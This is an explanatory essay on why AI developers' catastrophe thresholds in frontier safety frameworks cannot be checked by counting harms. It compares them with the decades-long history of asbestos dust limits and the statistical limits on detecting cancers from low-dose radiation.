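# Missing outcome data in AI catastrophe thresholds, compared with delayed harm from asbestos and low-dose radiation

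## What is outcome feedback, and how can a safety rule lack it?

Outcome feedback is the correction of a safety rule by observing what harm, if any, occurs under it. Authorities have changed road layouts, building codes and drug doses in this way, after people were harmed and someone counted the cases. Some rules have gone without this correction. Limits on asbestos dust were in force for decades before the deaths that occurred under them became known. The cancers from low doses of ionising radiation (such as X-rays and gamma rays) are too few to distinguish from those people get anyway, so counting them has never settled whether the limits are right. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published their own rules aimed at catastrophes that have never happened.

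### The loop when it works

Ipley crossroads, in the New Forest in southern England, is a fair example of the ordinary process, including how slow it is. The cycling news site road.cc reported more than 50 collisions there within two decades and the deaths of two cyclists, in 2012 and 2016. Five years after the second death, Hampshire County Council began to replace the crossroads with a staggered junction, where the side roads join the main road at separate points so that nobody can drive straight across. The work cost about £500,000 and took 16 weeks instead of the expected six, according to the Advertiser and Times' *New Forest accident blackspot Ipley Crossroads reopens*.

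This small case contains the whole feedback loop. A rule (the layout, with its signs and markings) governs an exposure (traffic). Harm follows, somebody records it, and the authority revises the rule. Traffic then begins to test the new layout.

The effect of the new layout is less certain. In *Reflections on Ipley Crossroads* (2026), a local councillor called the change very successful but gave no crash figures, and fatal crashes at any one junction are so rare that a few quiet years could be luck. Pooling data from many junctions avoids this problem. Retting, Persaud and colleagues studied 24 American intersections where roundabouts had replaced stop signs and traffic signals, in *Crash and injury reduction following installation of roundabouts in the United States* (2001). Crashes fell by 38 percent, and crashes with injuries by 76 percent. Their statistical method, empirical Bayes, accounts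 for the fact that a junction with an unusually high number of crashes would probably have had fewer afterwards anyway.

Outcome feedback can work even when nobody understands how the harm happens. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes the London cholera outbreak of 1854, which killed about 500 people in one parish in ten days. The physician John Snow found that nearly all the early victims in the area had drunk from the Broad Street pump. He recommended removing its handle, and the authorities did so the next day. Most experts then thought that cholera spread through the air, and Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the organism responsible until thirty years later. The outbreak was already in decline when the handle came off, so the episode is weak evidence that the measure saved many lives. But it shows that a count of deaths could guide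 a decision while the accepted theory was wrong. It helped Snow greatly that cholera followed the contaminated water within hours.

The political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, treat this sort of trial and error as a necessary part of any decision about a complex problem. Even after good analysis, uncertainty is usually so great that some errors are inevitable, and people improve their choices by noticing and correcting the errors. This works only if an error is small enough to survive and, preferably, to reverse, and if its effects appear before too much more harm has built up. There must also be few enough hazards for somebody to be watching the right one. That was already doubtful for chemicals in the United States, where more than 60,000 were then in commercial use. A road junction meets all these conditions, since a crash happens at once, in a known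 place, and hurts a handful of people at most.

### Exposure limits and capability thresholds

Safety rules for hazardous substances and radiation usually set an exposure limit, which is the highest concentration or dose allowed. Every exposure limit relies on some belief about the dose-response relationship, which is how the probability of harm changes with the amount of exposure. If that belief is wrong, the limit may be too loose or needlessly strict.

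AI developers have no dose to measure. They set out their rules in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from a company's most capable models. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025. Nine of them used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. For instance, in the version of OpenAI's framework that METR surveyed, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before releasing the model.

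Both kinds of rule set a threshold where someone judges the risk too great to leave alone, and that threshold can be wrong. At a road junction, crashes would eventually expose the mistake. In other cases the mistake may go unnoticed because the harm is delayed, because it is hidden among ordinary cases of the same disease, or because nobody has observed it.

### Delayed harm

Latency is the time between an exposure and the appearance of the disease it causes. For mesothelioma, a cancer that usually attacks the lining of the lung and is strongly associated with asbestos, latency is typically at least 30 years, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026). The disease killed 2,146 people in Great Britain in 2024, and most current deaths result from the heavy industrial use of asbestos between 1950 and 1980. This year's death count mostly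 reflects workplace exposures from decades ago, so it would not yet show if today's exposure limit were too loose.

An invented example illustrates how much a delay of this length can conceal. Suppose that use of a material doubles every 10 years and has done so for a long time, that deaths are proportional to exposure, and that each death occurs exactly 30 years after the exposure that caused it. The running total of exposure then also doubles every 10 years. Suppose that total is 100 units in year 0.

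| Year | Exposure incurred so far | Exposure whose deaths have appeared | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12.5 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 200 | 25 | 1/8 |
| 20 | 400 | 50 | 1/8 |
| 30 | 800 | 100 | 1/8 |

By year 30 people have incurred 800 units of exposure, but the deaths seen so far all come from the 100 units incurred by year 0. The visible share of the eventual deaths from past exposure is therefore 100/800, or one eighth. Exposure doubles three times in 30 years, and each doubling halves the share. In general, for a latency of L years and a doubling time of D years, the share is 2^(−L/D). With a latency of one year and the same growth in use, about 93 percent of the eventual deaths would already be on record.

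Waiting does not improve matters while use keeps growing, as the last column of the table shows. If the regulator bans the material in year 30, seven eighths of the deaths from exposure up to that day are still to come. Yearly deaths keep rising for another 30 years, to eight times their level on the day of the ban.

Real asbestos output followed this pattern fairly closely. In the U.S. Geological Survey's *Asbestos Statistics* (2008), world mine production rises from 84,700 tonnes in 1910 to 3.49 million tonnes in 1970, doubling roughly every 11 years. The annual figures add up to 61.5 million tonnes for 1900 to 1970, of which only 8.2 million, or 13 percent, had been mined by the end of 1940. Tonnes mined are only a rough guide to what people breathed, and the figures for the earliest years cover just a few countries. But mesothelioma typically appears 30 years or more after exposure, so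 the share of its eventual deaths that had occurred by 1970 was, if anything, probably smaller than 13 percent.

The same reasoning applies where the harm is a single large event. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié model a society that pushes some stock to untried levels, with climate change as one application. Each new level may trigger a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay, so a catastrophe may already be under way because of steps taken years earlier. They show how to estimate this risk from prior beliefs and the history of the stock, and find that the best policy can be to stop trying new levels for a time and resume later. A year without a catastrophe gives some reassurance about steps taken long ago, but much less about steps taken last month.

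### Hidden harm

Delayed harm does eventually appear, and mesothelioma is easy to notice when it does because it is so closely tied to asbestos. Harm from low-dose radiation is harder to detect. Any cancers it causes are of ordinary kinds, and a doctor examining a single patient cannot tell what caused the cancer. The excess would have to be found in the total number of cases, where it would be very small.

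The US National Academies, in a brief on their BEIR VII report on radiation risk, define low doses as those up to about 100 millisieverts, roughly the dose from ten whole-body CT scans. The BEIR VII committee estimated that a 100-millisievert dose would cause cancer in about one person in 100, while about 42 of the same 100 would develop cancer from other causes. At a hundredth of that dose, radiation would cause far fewer cancers.

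Neither waiting longer nor running laboratory experiments would solve this. In *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1986) wrote that researchers would have to examine many millions of mice to show with 95 percent confidence that a dose of 100 millirems (one millisievert) causes mutations. He thought this possible in principle but impossible in practice, and even a successful experiment would leave open how far the result applied to humans. Weinberg called this kind of problem "trans-science", meaning questions about the world that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer.

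A harm that nobody can detect may not exist. A 1972 report estimated that exposing the entire US population to 170 millirems a year would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths annually. Weinberg, in the essay that opens the first part of the National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986), accepted the upper figure but rejected the lower one because the true minimum might be zero. High doses of radiation clearly cause cancer, so although it is uncertain how low a dose can be and still cause harm, a regulator can at least start from doses where the effect is plain.

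### Harm that nobody has observed

AI catastrophe has no such starting point. Developers define catastrophe differently; METR offers, as one possible definition, a risk of thousands of deaths or of damage equivalent to billions of dollars. The harms covered by the frameworks include mass-casualty weapons built with a model's help, and no such event is on record. OpenAI defines its top threshold, "Critical", as covering new routes to severe harm "with no ready precedent".

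An empty record of this sort can occur whether or not the danger is real. Suppose a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It might be widely used for years before anyone tried to make one, or those who tried might fail at a step where the model was no help. In either case the record would be empty despite the danger. It would also be empty if the model's advice made no practical difference, or if the developer's safeguards had stopped every attempt. These situations call for very different rules, but a regulator cannot distinguish them by counting catastrophes, because the count is zero in all of them.

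Morone and Woodhouse had a similar problem in explaining why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States. The country might have been lucky. The damage might not yet have emerged, as with cancers from chemicals of the previous twenty years. Officials might have dealt with each danger as it came and learned nothing that would help with the next. Or they might have had a deliberate system for finding and reducing risks. The good record could not settle which explanation was right, because any of the four could have produced it. Morone and Woodhouse therefore looked at what regulators had done in five fields, including nuclear power, toxic chemicals and recombinant DNA research. They concluded that the elements of a sensible system existed but were often poorly developed or unevenly applied. This is evidence about how the rules work, and drawing conclusions about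 safety from it also requires an argument that such rules reduce harm.

When accidents are merely rare, experience eventually accumulates. Weinberg expected the operating record of nuclear reactors to narrow the range of plausible accident rates over time, but he held that any predicted probability must remain highly uncertain until such experience exists. AI developers are at that early stage. They also have a reason not to wait for outcomes to correct them, because they would learn that a threshold was too lax from the catastrophe it was supposed to prevent.

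Two questions follow. The first is whether a developer's claim that a model is safe is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be false. Years without a catastrophe are consistent with the model being either safe or unsafe. The second is what proxy evidence (observations of something other than the harm itself) can replace outcome data, and how much to trust it.

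## Why did asbestos limits stand for decades before the deaths corrected them?

Asbestos causes three main fatal diseases. Scarring of the lungs appears first after exposure, then lung cancer, then mesothelioma, and doctors recognised them in that order. The main limits on asbestos dust were aimed only at the scarring, including the British limit introduced in 1969, when doctors already knew of the link to both cancers. The long delays between exposure and disease explain much of this, but not all. A factory inspector described the danger in 1898, and some companies later withheld or tried to suppress findings.

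### Three diseases, found in order of delay

In asbestosis, scar tissue grows in the lungs around inhaled fibres. The lungs have a large reserve, so a worker notices little until the scarring has used it up. In *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*, the British factory inspectors Merewether and Price (1930) estimated that very dusty work could produce the full disease in seven to nine years and death after about 13 years. In less dusty work, the disease took 15 to 25 years to develop fully.

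The cancers take longer to appear. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's study of early warnings, puts the usual delay after first exposure at 20 to 25 years for lung cancer and about 40 years for mesothelioma.

| Disease | Usual delay | Early case reports | Link widely accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 7 to 25 years | 1906 | 1930 |
| Lung cancer | 20 to 25 years | 1930s | 1938 in Germany, after 1955 in Britain |
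| Mesothelioma | About 40 years | 1940s | 1960 to 1964 |

The industry was young, which explains much of this order. Merewether and Price wrote in 1930 that its great expansion had begun less than 30 years before. Mesothelioma usually takes 40 years from first exposure to develop, and hardly anyone could have been exposed that long ago. Many of the most heavily exposed workers would not have lived that long anyway. Merewether and Price collected details of ten people who had died mainly of asbestosis after working with asbestos for 9 to 24 years.

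Smoking also made it harder to show which lung cancers were due to asbestos. German authorities accepted the link between asbestos and lung cancer in 1938, when the disease was still fairly uncommon, but smoking then drove up the number of cases. According to Gee and Greenberg, later studies found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than 50. Mesothelioma was easier to link to asbestos, but someone had to be looking for it when the cases finally appeared.

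### The survey behind the British rules of 1931

In February 1928, doctors in Glasgow were treating an asbestos worker whose lungs were badly scarred, although he did not have tuberculosis, which doctors usually suspected in such cases. The Factory Department of the Home Office had known of only two deaths that doctors attributed even partly to asbestos. It sent Merewether, a medical inspector, to find out whether the case was isolated.

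He examined 374 workers who handled pure or nearly pure asbestos, and excluded 11 whose earlier jobs might have damaged their lungs. He found definite fibrosis (scarring) in 95 of the remaining 363. Long-serving workers were scarce, so he deliberately overrepresented them in his sample. The report also gives the length of service of 775 workers in several factories, which shows how unusual his sample was.

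| Years employed | Workers in several factories | Examined | With fibrosis | Share with fibrosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 483 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 200 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 51 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 24 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 17 | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Gee and Greenberg give 66 percent for the longest-serving group, but Merewether's own count is 17 out of 21.

Applying the rates in the last column to the 775 workers gives about 94 cases of fibrosis, or just under one in eight. A doctor who examined everyone in those factories would have found most people well, because 62 percent of them had worked there for less than five years, too short a time for the disease to show. The risk to somebody who stayed for 20 years was several times higher than the average.

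Even the figure of 81 percent is incomplete, because all but one of the people Merewether examined were at work on the day he saw them. He acknowledged that he must have missed advanced cases, and during the inquiry he heard of former asbestos workers who were at home or in sanatoria with chest complaints. He was also looking for fibrosis, and he would have learned almost nothing from such a survey about cancers that take 20 or 40 years to appear.

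The next problem was to decide how much dust to allow. Merewether had noticed that spinners, who worked in less dust than most, had much less fibrosis. Among people with 10 to 14 years' service, about 7 percent of the spinners had it, against 49 percent in the dustier processes. But the spinners' rate also rose from about the fifteenth year of service. Merewether concluded that dust would have to fall below the spinners' level to keep the disease from developing fully within a working lifetime.

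*Too little, too late* (Bartrip, 1998) describes how a committee of inspectors and manufacturers turned this observation into a working rule. The committee took the conditions of flyer spinning (one method of making yarn) without exhaust ventilation as a "dust datum", and only dustier processes needed special precautions. Spinning rooms may by then have been cleaner than when the sick spinners inhaled their dust, but nobody knew by how much. The benchmark was therefore close to a level at which people were known to fall ill, though later than their colleagues.

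The Factory Inspectorate drew up regulations on this basis and the Home Office issued them. They took effect in March 1932 but did not cover work on board ships, where men fitted asbestos insulation in confined spaces. The trade unions had asked for compulsory exhaust ventilation during ship reconditioning, but the Home Office official in charge told them it was impractical. Enforcement was light even in the factories. Gee and Greenberg report two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

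Merewether expected the rules to greatly reduce fibrosis within about a decade. He also wrote that only statistics from regular medical examinations of the workers could reliably test the rules. He was describing outcome feedback, but examinations for scarring could correct the rules only for asbestosis.

### The American limit of 1938

Dreessen, Dallavalle and colleagues examined just over 500 workers at North Carolina textile mills for the Public Health Service and measured the dust in the air. They found only a few doubtful cases of asbestosis below 5 million particles per cubic foot, so they proposed that concentration as a tentative limit in *Asbestosis. Study of asbestosis in asbestos textile industry* (1938). American hygienists used it as a guideline for more than 20 years.

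The study had the same weaknesses as Merewether's, but they were worse. Most of the workers had been in the industry for less than ten years, which was too short a time to rule out later disease. Shortly before the survey, the mills had also dismissed about 150 employees, many of them because they were suspected of having asbestosis, so the survey missed some of the sick. The absence of clear cases at low dust levels was therefore weak evidence that those levels were safe.

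A survey of current workers can greatly understate how common a disease is if sick workers have left. Suppose 100 people start work together and 40 of them have asbestosis after 20 years. If 30 of those 40 have left by then and everyone else has stayed, a survey of the remaining 70 will find ten cases, a rate of 14 percent instead of the true 40 percent. Better X-rays would not correct this error, because the survey excludes the workers who left.

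Shipyards provide an example of the short-service problem. Fleischer and Drinker (1946) reported on about 1,000 pipe coverers who worked with asbestos insulation in yards building US naval vessels. They found asbestosis in three of the men and judged the work relatively safe. However, all three had been doing it for more than 20 years, while about 95 percent of those examined had been doing it for less than ten. The three cases could equally have been an early sign that many of the others would develop asbestosis later.

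### The British standard of 1968–69

Thirty years later, British hygienists had better measurements and a more explicit method. In 1968, a committee of the British Occupational Hygiene Society proposed a limit of 2 fibres per millilitre of air for chrysotile, or white asbestos, the most widely used type. It based the figure on 290 workers at an asbestos textile factory in Rochdale, Lancashire, each with at least ten years' service since 1933.

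The committee estimated cumulative exposure by multiplying the concentration of fibres by the years spent breathing it. It calculated that no more than about 1 percent of workers would develop early signs of asbestosis after 100 fibre-years per millilitre. Spread over a working life of 50 years, this gives

100 ÷ 50 = 2 fibres per millilitre.

This reasoning at least made the accepted risk explicit, so others could check it. But the workers studied were again those still employed, and few had been exposed for close to 50 years. According to Gee and Greenberg, the epidemiologist Julian Peto told a government inquiry in the late 1970s that about one in ten workers exposed at the limit would get asbestosis. If he was right, the risk was around ten times what the committee had intended.

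The limit also left out cancer, even though evidence on lung cancer had by then been in print for more than a decade. The delay before cases appeared therefore no longer explained the omission.

### The studies that counted the dead

Some of that evidence came from the same Rochdale factory. Its owner, Turner Brothers, had looked for excess lung cancer among its workers three times and found none, but the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1953 the firm asked an outside epidemiologist, Richard Doll, to study the question.

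Doll followed 113 men who had worked in the dusty areas for at least 20 years and compared their deaths with those expected from national rates. Eleven died of lung cancer, compared with fewer than one expected. He estimated their risk at roughly ten times that of the general population. The directors tried to stop publication, but his paper appeared in 1955.

Doll's group was small compared with the earlier surveys, but he counted deaths among people who had been exposed for long enough, while the surveys had counted scars among people who were fit to work. The factory could still claim that it had solved the problem, because most of the men had worked in the dustier conditions before the rules came into force, and Doll himself thought that the risk had fallen since.

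Evidence about the harm from today's dust arrives in 20 to 40 years, by which time dust levels have usually fallen. People can then dismiss the evidence as a result of past conditions, and nobody can test whether present conditions are safe until another 20 to 40 years have passed. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". In 1964 researchers followed up Doll's group of workers and suggested that the specific hazards to life might have been "completely eliminated". Within four years doctors had diagnosed further mesotheliomas among people from the factory. One was in a man who had started in its regulated areas only in 1937, and another was in somebody exposed for just seven months.

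Follow-up that is too short can produce a null result (no sign of the harm) even in a very large group. The table *Summary of asbestos cohort study design characteristics* lists a study by Braun and Truan of 6,091 Quebec miners employed in 1950 with at least five years' exposure. Braun and Truan followed the miners only until 1955 and reported no significant excess of lung cancer. Their group was more than 50 times the size of Doll's, but a larger group does little to make up for short follow-up when a cancer takes two decades to appear.

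A different kind of study linked asbestos to mesothelioma. In South Africa, a local doctor named Sleggs noticed several cases of this very rare cancer near the asbestos mines and sent some to the pathologist J. C. Wagner. They toured the area, questioned the colleagues and families of the dead, and found earlier contact with asbestos in all but two of 47 cases, according to Gee and Greenberg. Some of the patients had never worked with asbestos but had played on waste dumps as children. Wagner and colleagues published the findings in 1960. Because they had started from the sick and had no count of everyone exposed, they could not show how likely a miner was to get the disease. Still, the cancer is so rare in people without exposure that the pattern was hard to dismiss.

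In London, Newhouse and Thompson (1965) studied 76 patients whose records a hospital had kept for decades. More than half had worked with asbestos or lived with somebody who did. Among the others, a third had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. The research depended on records that happened to survive. The local health authorities destroyed some medical notes within three years, but the factory had a file on every employee since it opened in 1913. Newhouse and Thompson identified nine men from this file, and nine married women after relatives supplied their maiden names. A disease that appears 40 years after exposure is easy to miss when a woman's medical and employment records have different surnames.

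The New York physician Irving Selikoff faced a similar obstacle when the company whose workers he was treating refused him access to its records. He and his colleagues instead used the membership lists of the insulation workers' union, which covered men regardless of employer. Of 632 men who had joined the trade before 1943, 45 had died of cancer of the lung or its lining by the end of 1962, compared with fewer than seven expected. He also examined living members and found asbestosis in 339 of the 392 who had started work at least 20 years earlier.

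These men had done much the same work as the shipyard pipe coverers whom Fleischer and Drinker had thought relatively safe. Insulation workers on building sites were also assumed to have fairly light, intermittent exposure. Selikoff could see the harm because he had enough men with long histories and could count those who had died. His results also suggested that researchers had been studying the wrong places. Peto later called the focus on factories, at the expense of people who used asbestos products, a "stupid mistake".

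By 1995 there had been enough mesothelioma deaths in Britain to forecast the rest of the epidemic. In *The Lancet*, Peto and colleagues used the death rates of men born in different periods to project that annual male deaths would peak at between 2,700 and 3,300 in about 2020. Deaths kept rising into the 2010s, as projected, but the projected peak was too high. The latest official count, 2,146 for men and women together, is about a fifth below even the lower projection for men alone. Decades of data had proved that asbestos killed, but were not enough to forecast accurately the deaths from exposures that had already happened.

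### How much does latency explain?

Warnings about asbestosis came very early, although the delay between exposure and disease makes early ignorance understandable. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, described the jagged particles in asbestos dust and wrote that it had harmed workers. She saw that the harm would be hard to prove because a few old workers thrive in any unhealthy trade. She thought only a comparison of death rates would show what had happened to the others, but considered such figures practically unattainable with the time and opportunity available.

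In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry about a patient who had died of scarred lungs after working with asbestos for about 14 years. The man had said that ten people were working in the carding room when he joined and he was the only one still alive, but nobody checked his story. In the same year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women at an asbestos textile factory. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1927 a foreman in a Massachusetts asbestos plant filed the first official US compensation claim for an asbestos disease, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*.

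Historians disagree about how much blame these warnings justify. Bartrip argues that listing them together gives a false picture of what officials knew. One early discussion filled less than six lines of a 536-page annual report, and a standard book on dangerous trades mentioned asbestos once in 891 pages. The 1921 census recorded only 3,762 people in the industry, and those who fell ill tended to leave and could easily be mistaken for tuberculosis patients. An official inquiry in 1917 found no further evidence against asbestos. Once doctors published convincing cases in the 1920s, the inspectors investigated and produced rules within about four years, and Bartrip found no complaint of delay from anyone involved at the time.

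Thomas Legge, the former chief medical inspector, later wrote that "opportunities for discovery and prevention" had been "badly missed". Gee and Greenberg open their chapter with this remark, treating it as an admission that the disaster was avoidable. Bartrip replies that almost anyone could say the same about their career in hindsight, and that the remark is not an admission of negligence.

Bartrip is persuasive about the inspectors after 1928 and about the danger of reading later knowledge into a few sentences from 1898. His argument is weaker for the years before 1928, when evidence was scarce partly because nobody had looked for it. Asbestosis could kill within about 13 years, so an inquiry in 1906 could have started with the nine other people in the carding room, without waiting for a new generation of workers to fall ill.

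He also defends the rules by comparing deaths with the size of the industry. Inspectors recorded 18 asbestosis deaths in 1957, twice as many as in 1931, while imports had grown by more than 600 percent. But the people who died in 1957 had mostly breathed the dust many years earlier, when the industry was far smaller. As in the doubling example, rapid growth would have lowered deaths per tonne even if the rules had no effect.

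Concealment played a larger part once companies had their own evidence. A 1932 survey covered all 1,140 employees of an American manufacturer and led to a recommendation that the company warn its workers about excessive exposure. The survey did not appear in the medical literature at the time, according to *An early study of pulmonary asbestosis among manufacturing workers*. By 1949 the industry also had two unpublished American reports of extra respiratory cancers in mice. Baur and Frank argue in *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests* that companies have continued to play down the cancer risk of chrysotile in recent years, even after the bans.

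Latency made it easier for the limits to stand. When harm appears decades after the work, researchers need employment records to connect the two, and the employer usually has them. Doll needed Turner Brothers' cooperation, and Selikoff succeeded without a company's help only because the union had its own lists.

Doll, Wagner and Selikoff had all published on asbestos and cancer before Britain set its 1969 limit, so neither secrecy nor latency can explain why the limit ignored cancer. The government took about 30 years after Doll's paper to accept lung cancer from asbestos as an industrial disease for compensation, and then only in people who also had asbestosis. Asbestos was useful and cheap, and its price did not include the cost of the illness it caused. In 1967 *The Lancet* called it ludicrous to outlaw such a valuable material in all circumstances, and claimed that it could save more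 lives than it endangered.

The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, and officials expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a ban in 1965, after the evidence on mesothelioma was widely accepted, would have prevented about 34,000 of these cases. The estimate depends on assumptions about what would have replaced asbestos and how quickly people would have stopped using it. If it is right, about two thirds of the cases resulted from the delay in acting on what was known by 1965, and the rest would have occurred even with a ban that year.

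### The limits today

The European Union has banned new uses of all asbestos since 2005. A 2023 directive gave member states until December 2025 to cut the limit for workers still exposed to it from 0.1 to 0.01 fibres per millilitre. The US Environmental Protection Agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile in 2024, but allowed several years to phase out some of them. In 2025 the agency told a court it would reconsider the ban, then dropped the plan. The US workplace limit is 0.1 fibres per millilitre, one twentieth of the British limit from the 1960s.

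Authorities can now set limits without waiting for people to die under them, because the earlier deaths provide a dose-response relationship. Dement, Harris and Symons, for instance, reconstructed the exposures of 768 American chrysotile textile workers between 1940 and 1975 from their jobs and the dust controls in use, which allowed them to compare death rates at different cumulative doses. The men had died of lung cancer at about three and a half times the expected rate.

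Estimating the risk of today's much lower asbestos exposures from past deaths means extrapolating below the doses at which most of those deaths occurred. In *Past, Present and Future of the Asbestos Struggle*, Lemen, a former US assistant surgeon general arguing for a worldwide ban, predicted 59,000 further deaths among American workers exposed only at the limit of 0.1 fibers per cubic centimeter, but nobody has counted those deaths. Most mesotheliomas from work done under the new European limit would not appear until after 2055.

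## Why can low-dose radiation limits still not be checked by counting cancers?

The earliest radiation limits were meant to prevent burns and other visible injuries, so doctors could check them by examining people's hands. The injuries appeared soon, and a small group of people was enough to show whether a limit worked. Today's limits are mainly meant to prevent cancer. At the doses they allow, the expected cancers are too few, compared with the cancers that occur anyway, for any practicable study to count. Regulators therefore estimate the risk at low doses from data on higher doses, using an assumption that the US government ordered its nuclear regulator to reconsider in 2025.

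### The tolerance dose

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and within months people who worked with them were reporting burns. Doctors began using the amount that reddens the skin as a rough unit of dose. In 1925, after looking at departments whose staff seemed healthy, the physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed that X-ray operators could safely receive a hundredth of that amount each month. This was a "tolerance dose", a dose that a person could supposedly absorb repeatedly without harm. In 1934 an American advisory committee set it at 0.1 roentgen a day, or roughly 1 millisievert (mSv) in modern units. The US limit for a member of the public is now 1 mSv a year.

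Radium taken into the body needed a separate limit. In the 1910s and 1920s, women who painted watch dials with luminous radium paint shaped their brushes with their lips and swallowed some of it. Radium settles in bone, and many of the women developed anaemia, decaying jaws and, later, bone cancers. By 1941 the physicist Robley Evans had measured the radium in fewer than 30 people, some of them injured. None of those with less than half a microgram in the body showed injury, so an American committee set the limit at a tenth of a microgram.

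Observing the health of exposed people provided some outcome feedback, and this method still works for injuries like burns. They occur only above a certain dose, which doctors can find by observation, and a limit can then be set some way below it. But a few dozen people who look well are weak evidence about a disease that might affect one person in a hundred, decades later.

Two discoveries undermined the idea of a dose that everybody could tolerate. In 1927 the geneticist Hermann Muller showed that X-rays cause inherited mutations in fruit flies, and later experiments found that the number of mutations rose in proportion to the dose, with no sign of a safe level. In 1944 the American physician Herman March reported that leukaemia caused about ten times as large a share of deaths among radiologists as among other doctors. Many of the radiologists had presumably worked for years without serious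 burns. By the 1950s the American committee had replaced the tolerance dose with a "permissible dose", accepting that some risk might remain.

Researchers have since found no clear increase in inherited damage among the children of atomic bomb survivors. The evidence for inherited damage, one of the two reasons for abandoning the tolerance dose, therefore still comes mainly from animals. The evidence on cancer became much stronger, mainly through studies of the survivors themselves.

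### The atomic bomb survivors

The Life Span Study follows about 120,000 people, of whom roughly 94,000 were in Hiroshima or Nagasaki when the bombs fell in 1945. The others were away at the time but lived in the cities later. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose from where the person was and what shielded them, and have tracked deaths since 1950 and cancer diagnoses since 1958.

Excess leukaemia cases appeared first, beginning two or three years after the atomic bombings, peaking within about a decade and then declining. Excess solid cancers (tumours in organs such as the lung, breast or stomach) emerged only after about ten years and have continued throughout the survivors' lives. These eventually far outnumbered the leukaemia cases, but anyone who had ended the study in 1955 would have concluded that leukaemia was the main danger.

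By 1998 the study had recorded 17,448 solid cancers. In 2007, Preston and colleagues attributed about 850 of them to radiation, though nobody can say which ones. The estimate comes from comparing cancer rates at different doses, and it is possible because some people received very large doses.

The atomic bomb survivors also provide some evidence about low doses, since more than half of the exposed group received less than 50 mSv (Brenner, Doll and colleagues, 2003, *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation*). Survivors who received between 5 and 125 mSv, with an average of 34 mSv, had significantly more deaths from solid cancer than those who received under 5 mSv. Some of this difference may be a recording error, since doctors may have been more likely to write cancer on the death certificate of someone who had been near the explosion. Records of diagnoses are less open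 to this bias, and they showed a similar but only borderline significant increase for doses of 5 to 100 mSv.

Another reason for caution is that the study began five years after the bombings, so it left out everyone who had died by then, and the survivors may have been unusually robust. They also received their dose almost at once, whereas a nuclear worker accumulates it over years.

### How many people would a count need?

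Suppose that n people each receive a dose D. Let b be the probability that a person develops cancer anyway, and let r be the extra probability of cancer per unit of dose. The group can then expect

background cancers = n·b

excess cancers = n·r·D.

The background is never exactly n·b. It varies by chance from one group to the next, typically by about √(n·b). To stand out, the excess has to be several times larger than this variation. Call the ratio of the two z:

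z = n·r·D ÷ √(n·b) = r·D·√(n/b).

Rearranging gives the number of people needed:

n = z²·b ÷ (r²·D²).

The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the dose, so a dose ten times smaller needs 100 times as many people. A larger study helps because the excess cancers grow in proportion to n, while chance variation grows only as the square root of n.

The BEIR VII estimates give r = 0.0001 per mSv and b = 0.42. The table uses z = 3, which gives a study a good chance of a statistically significant result, and assumes that risk is proportional to dose.

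| Dose (mSv) | People needed | Background cancers | Chance variation | Excess cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 378 | 159 | 13 | 38 |
| 100 | 37,800 | 15,900 | 126 | 378 |
| 10 | 3.8 million | 1.6 million | 1,260 | 3,780 |
| 1 | 378 million | 159 million | 12,600 | 37,800 |

With a background as high as 42 percent, √(n·b) overstates the chance variation by about 30 percent, so the true numbers are somewhat smaller. But the calculation also assumes that researchers know the background rate exactly and follow everyone until death. Brenner and colleagues give the same rule in round numbers, where a study that needs 500 people to measure the effect of 1,000 mSv would need 50,000 at 100 mSv and about 5 million at 10 mSv.

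The last row of the table shows the yearly limit for the public. To check one year's exposure at that limit, researchers would have to give that dose to more people than live in the United States and then wait several decades.

Even this would probably fail, because the two groups being compared are never quite alike. If the exposed people smoked slightly more, their background cancer rate might be half of one percent higher, or 0.4221 instead of 0.42. That would mean 21 extra cancers per 10,000 people, while a dose of 10 mSv would add only ten. A bigger study would not remove this false excess, but would make it look more certain.

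Some harms are much easier to find because the number of people needed in the formula is proportional to b. A cancer that is otherwise very rare will therefore show up in a small group. This is how a doctor in South Africa could notice mesothelioma from a handful of patients. The rarity of leukaemia also helped researchers when they began to study the bomb survivors.

### Drawing the line down to zero

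Regulators estimate the risk of low doses with the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. Researchers estimate the slope from doses with a measurable effect, then draw a straight line from there to zero. If 100 mSv causes cancer in one person in 100, then under LNT 1 mSv causes it in one in 10,000. A million people who each received 1 mSv would have 100 extra cancers among about 420,000 that would occur anyway.

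Those 100 cancers were calculated from the straight line, and nobody has observed them. The calculation also assumes that a slope measured in one population, such as Japanese city dwellers in 1945, applies to another, such as American power-plant workers today. Many experts think a dose does less harm when spread over years, so they reduce the slope by a correction factor, but the size of that factor is a matter of judgment.

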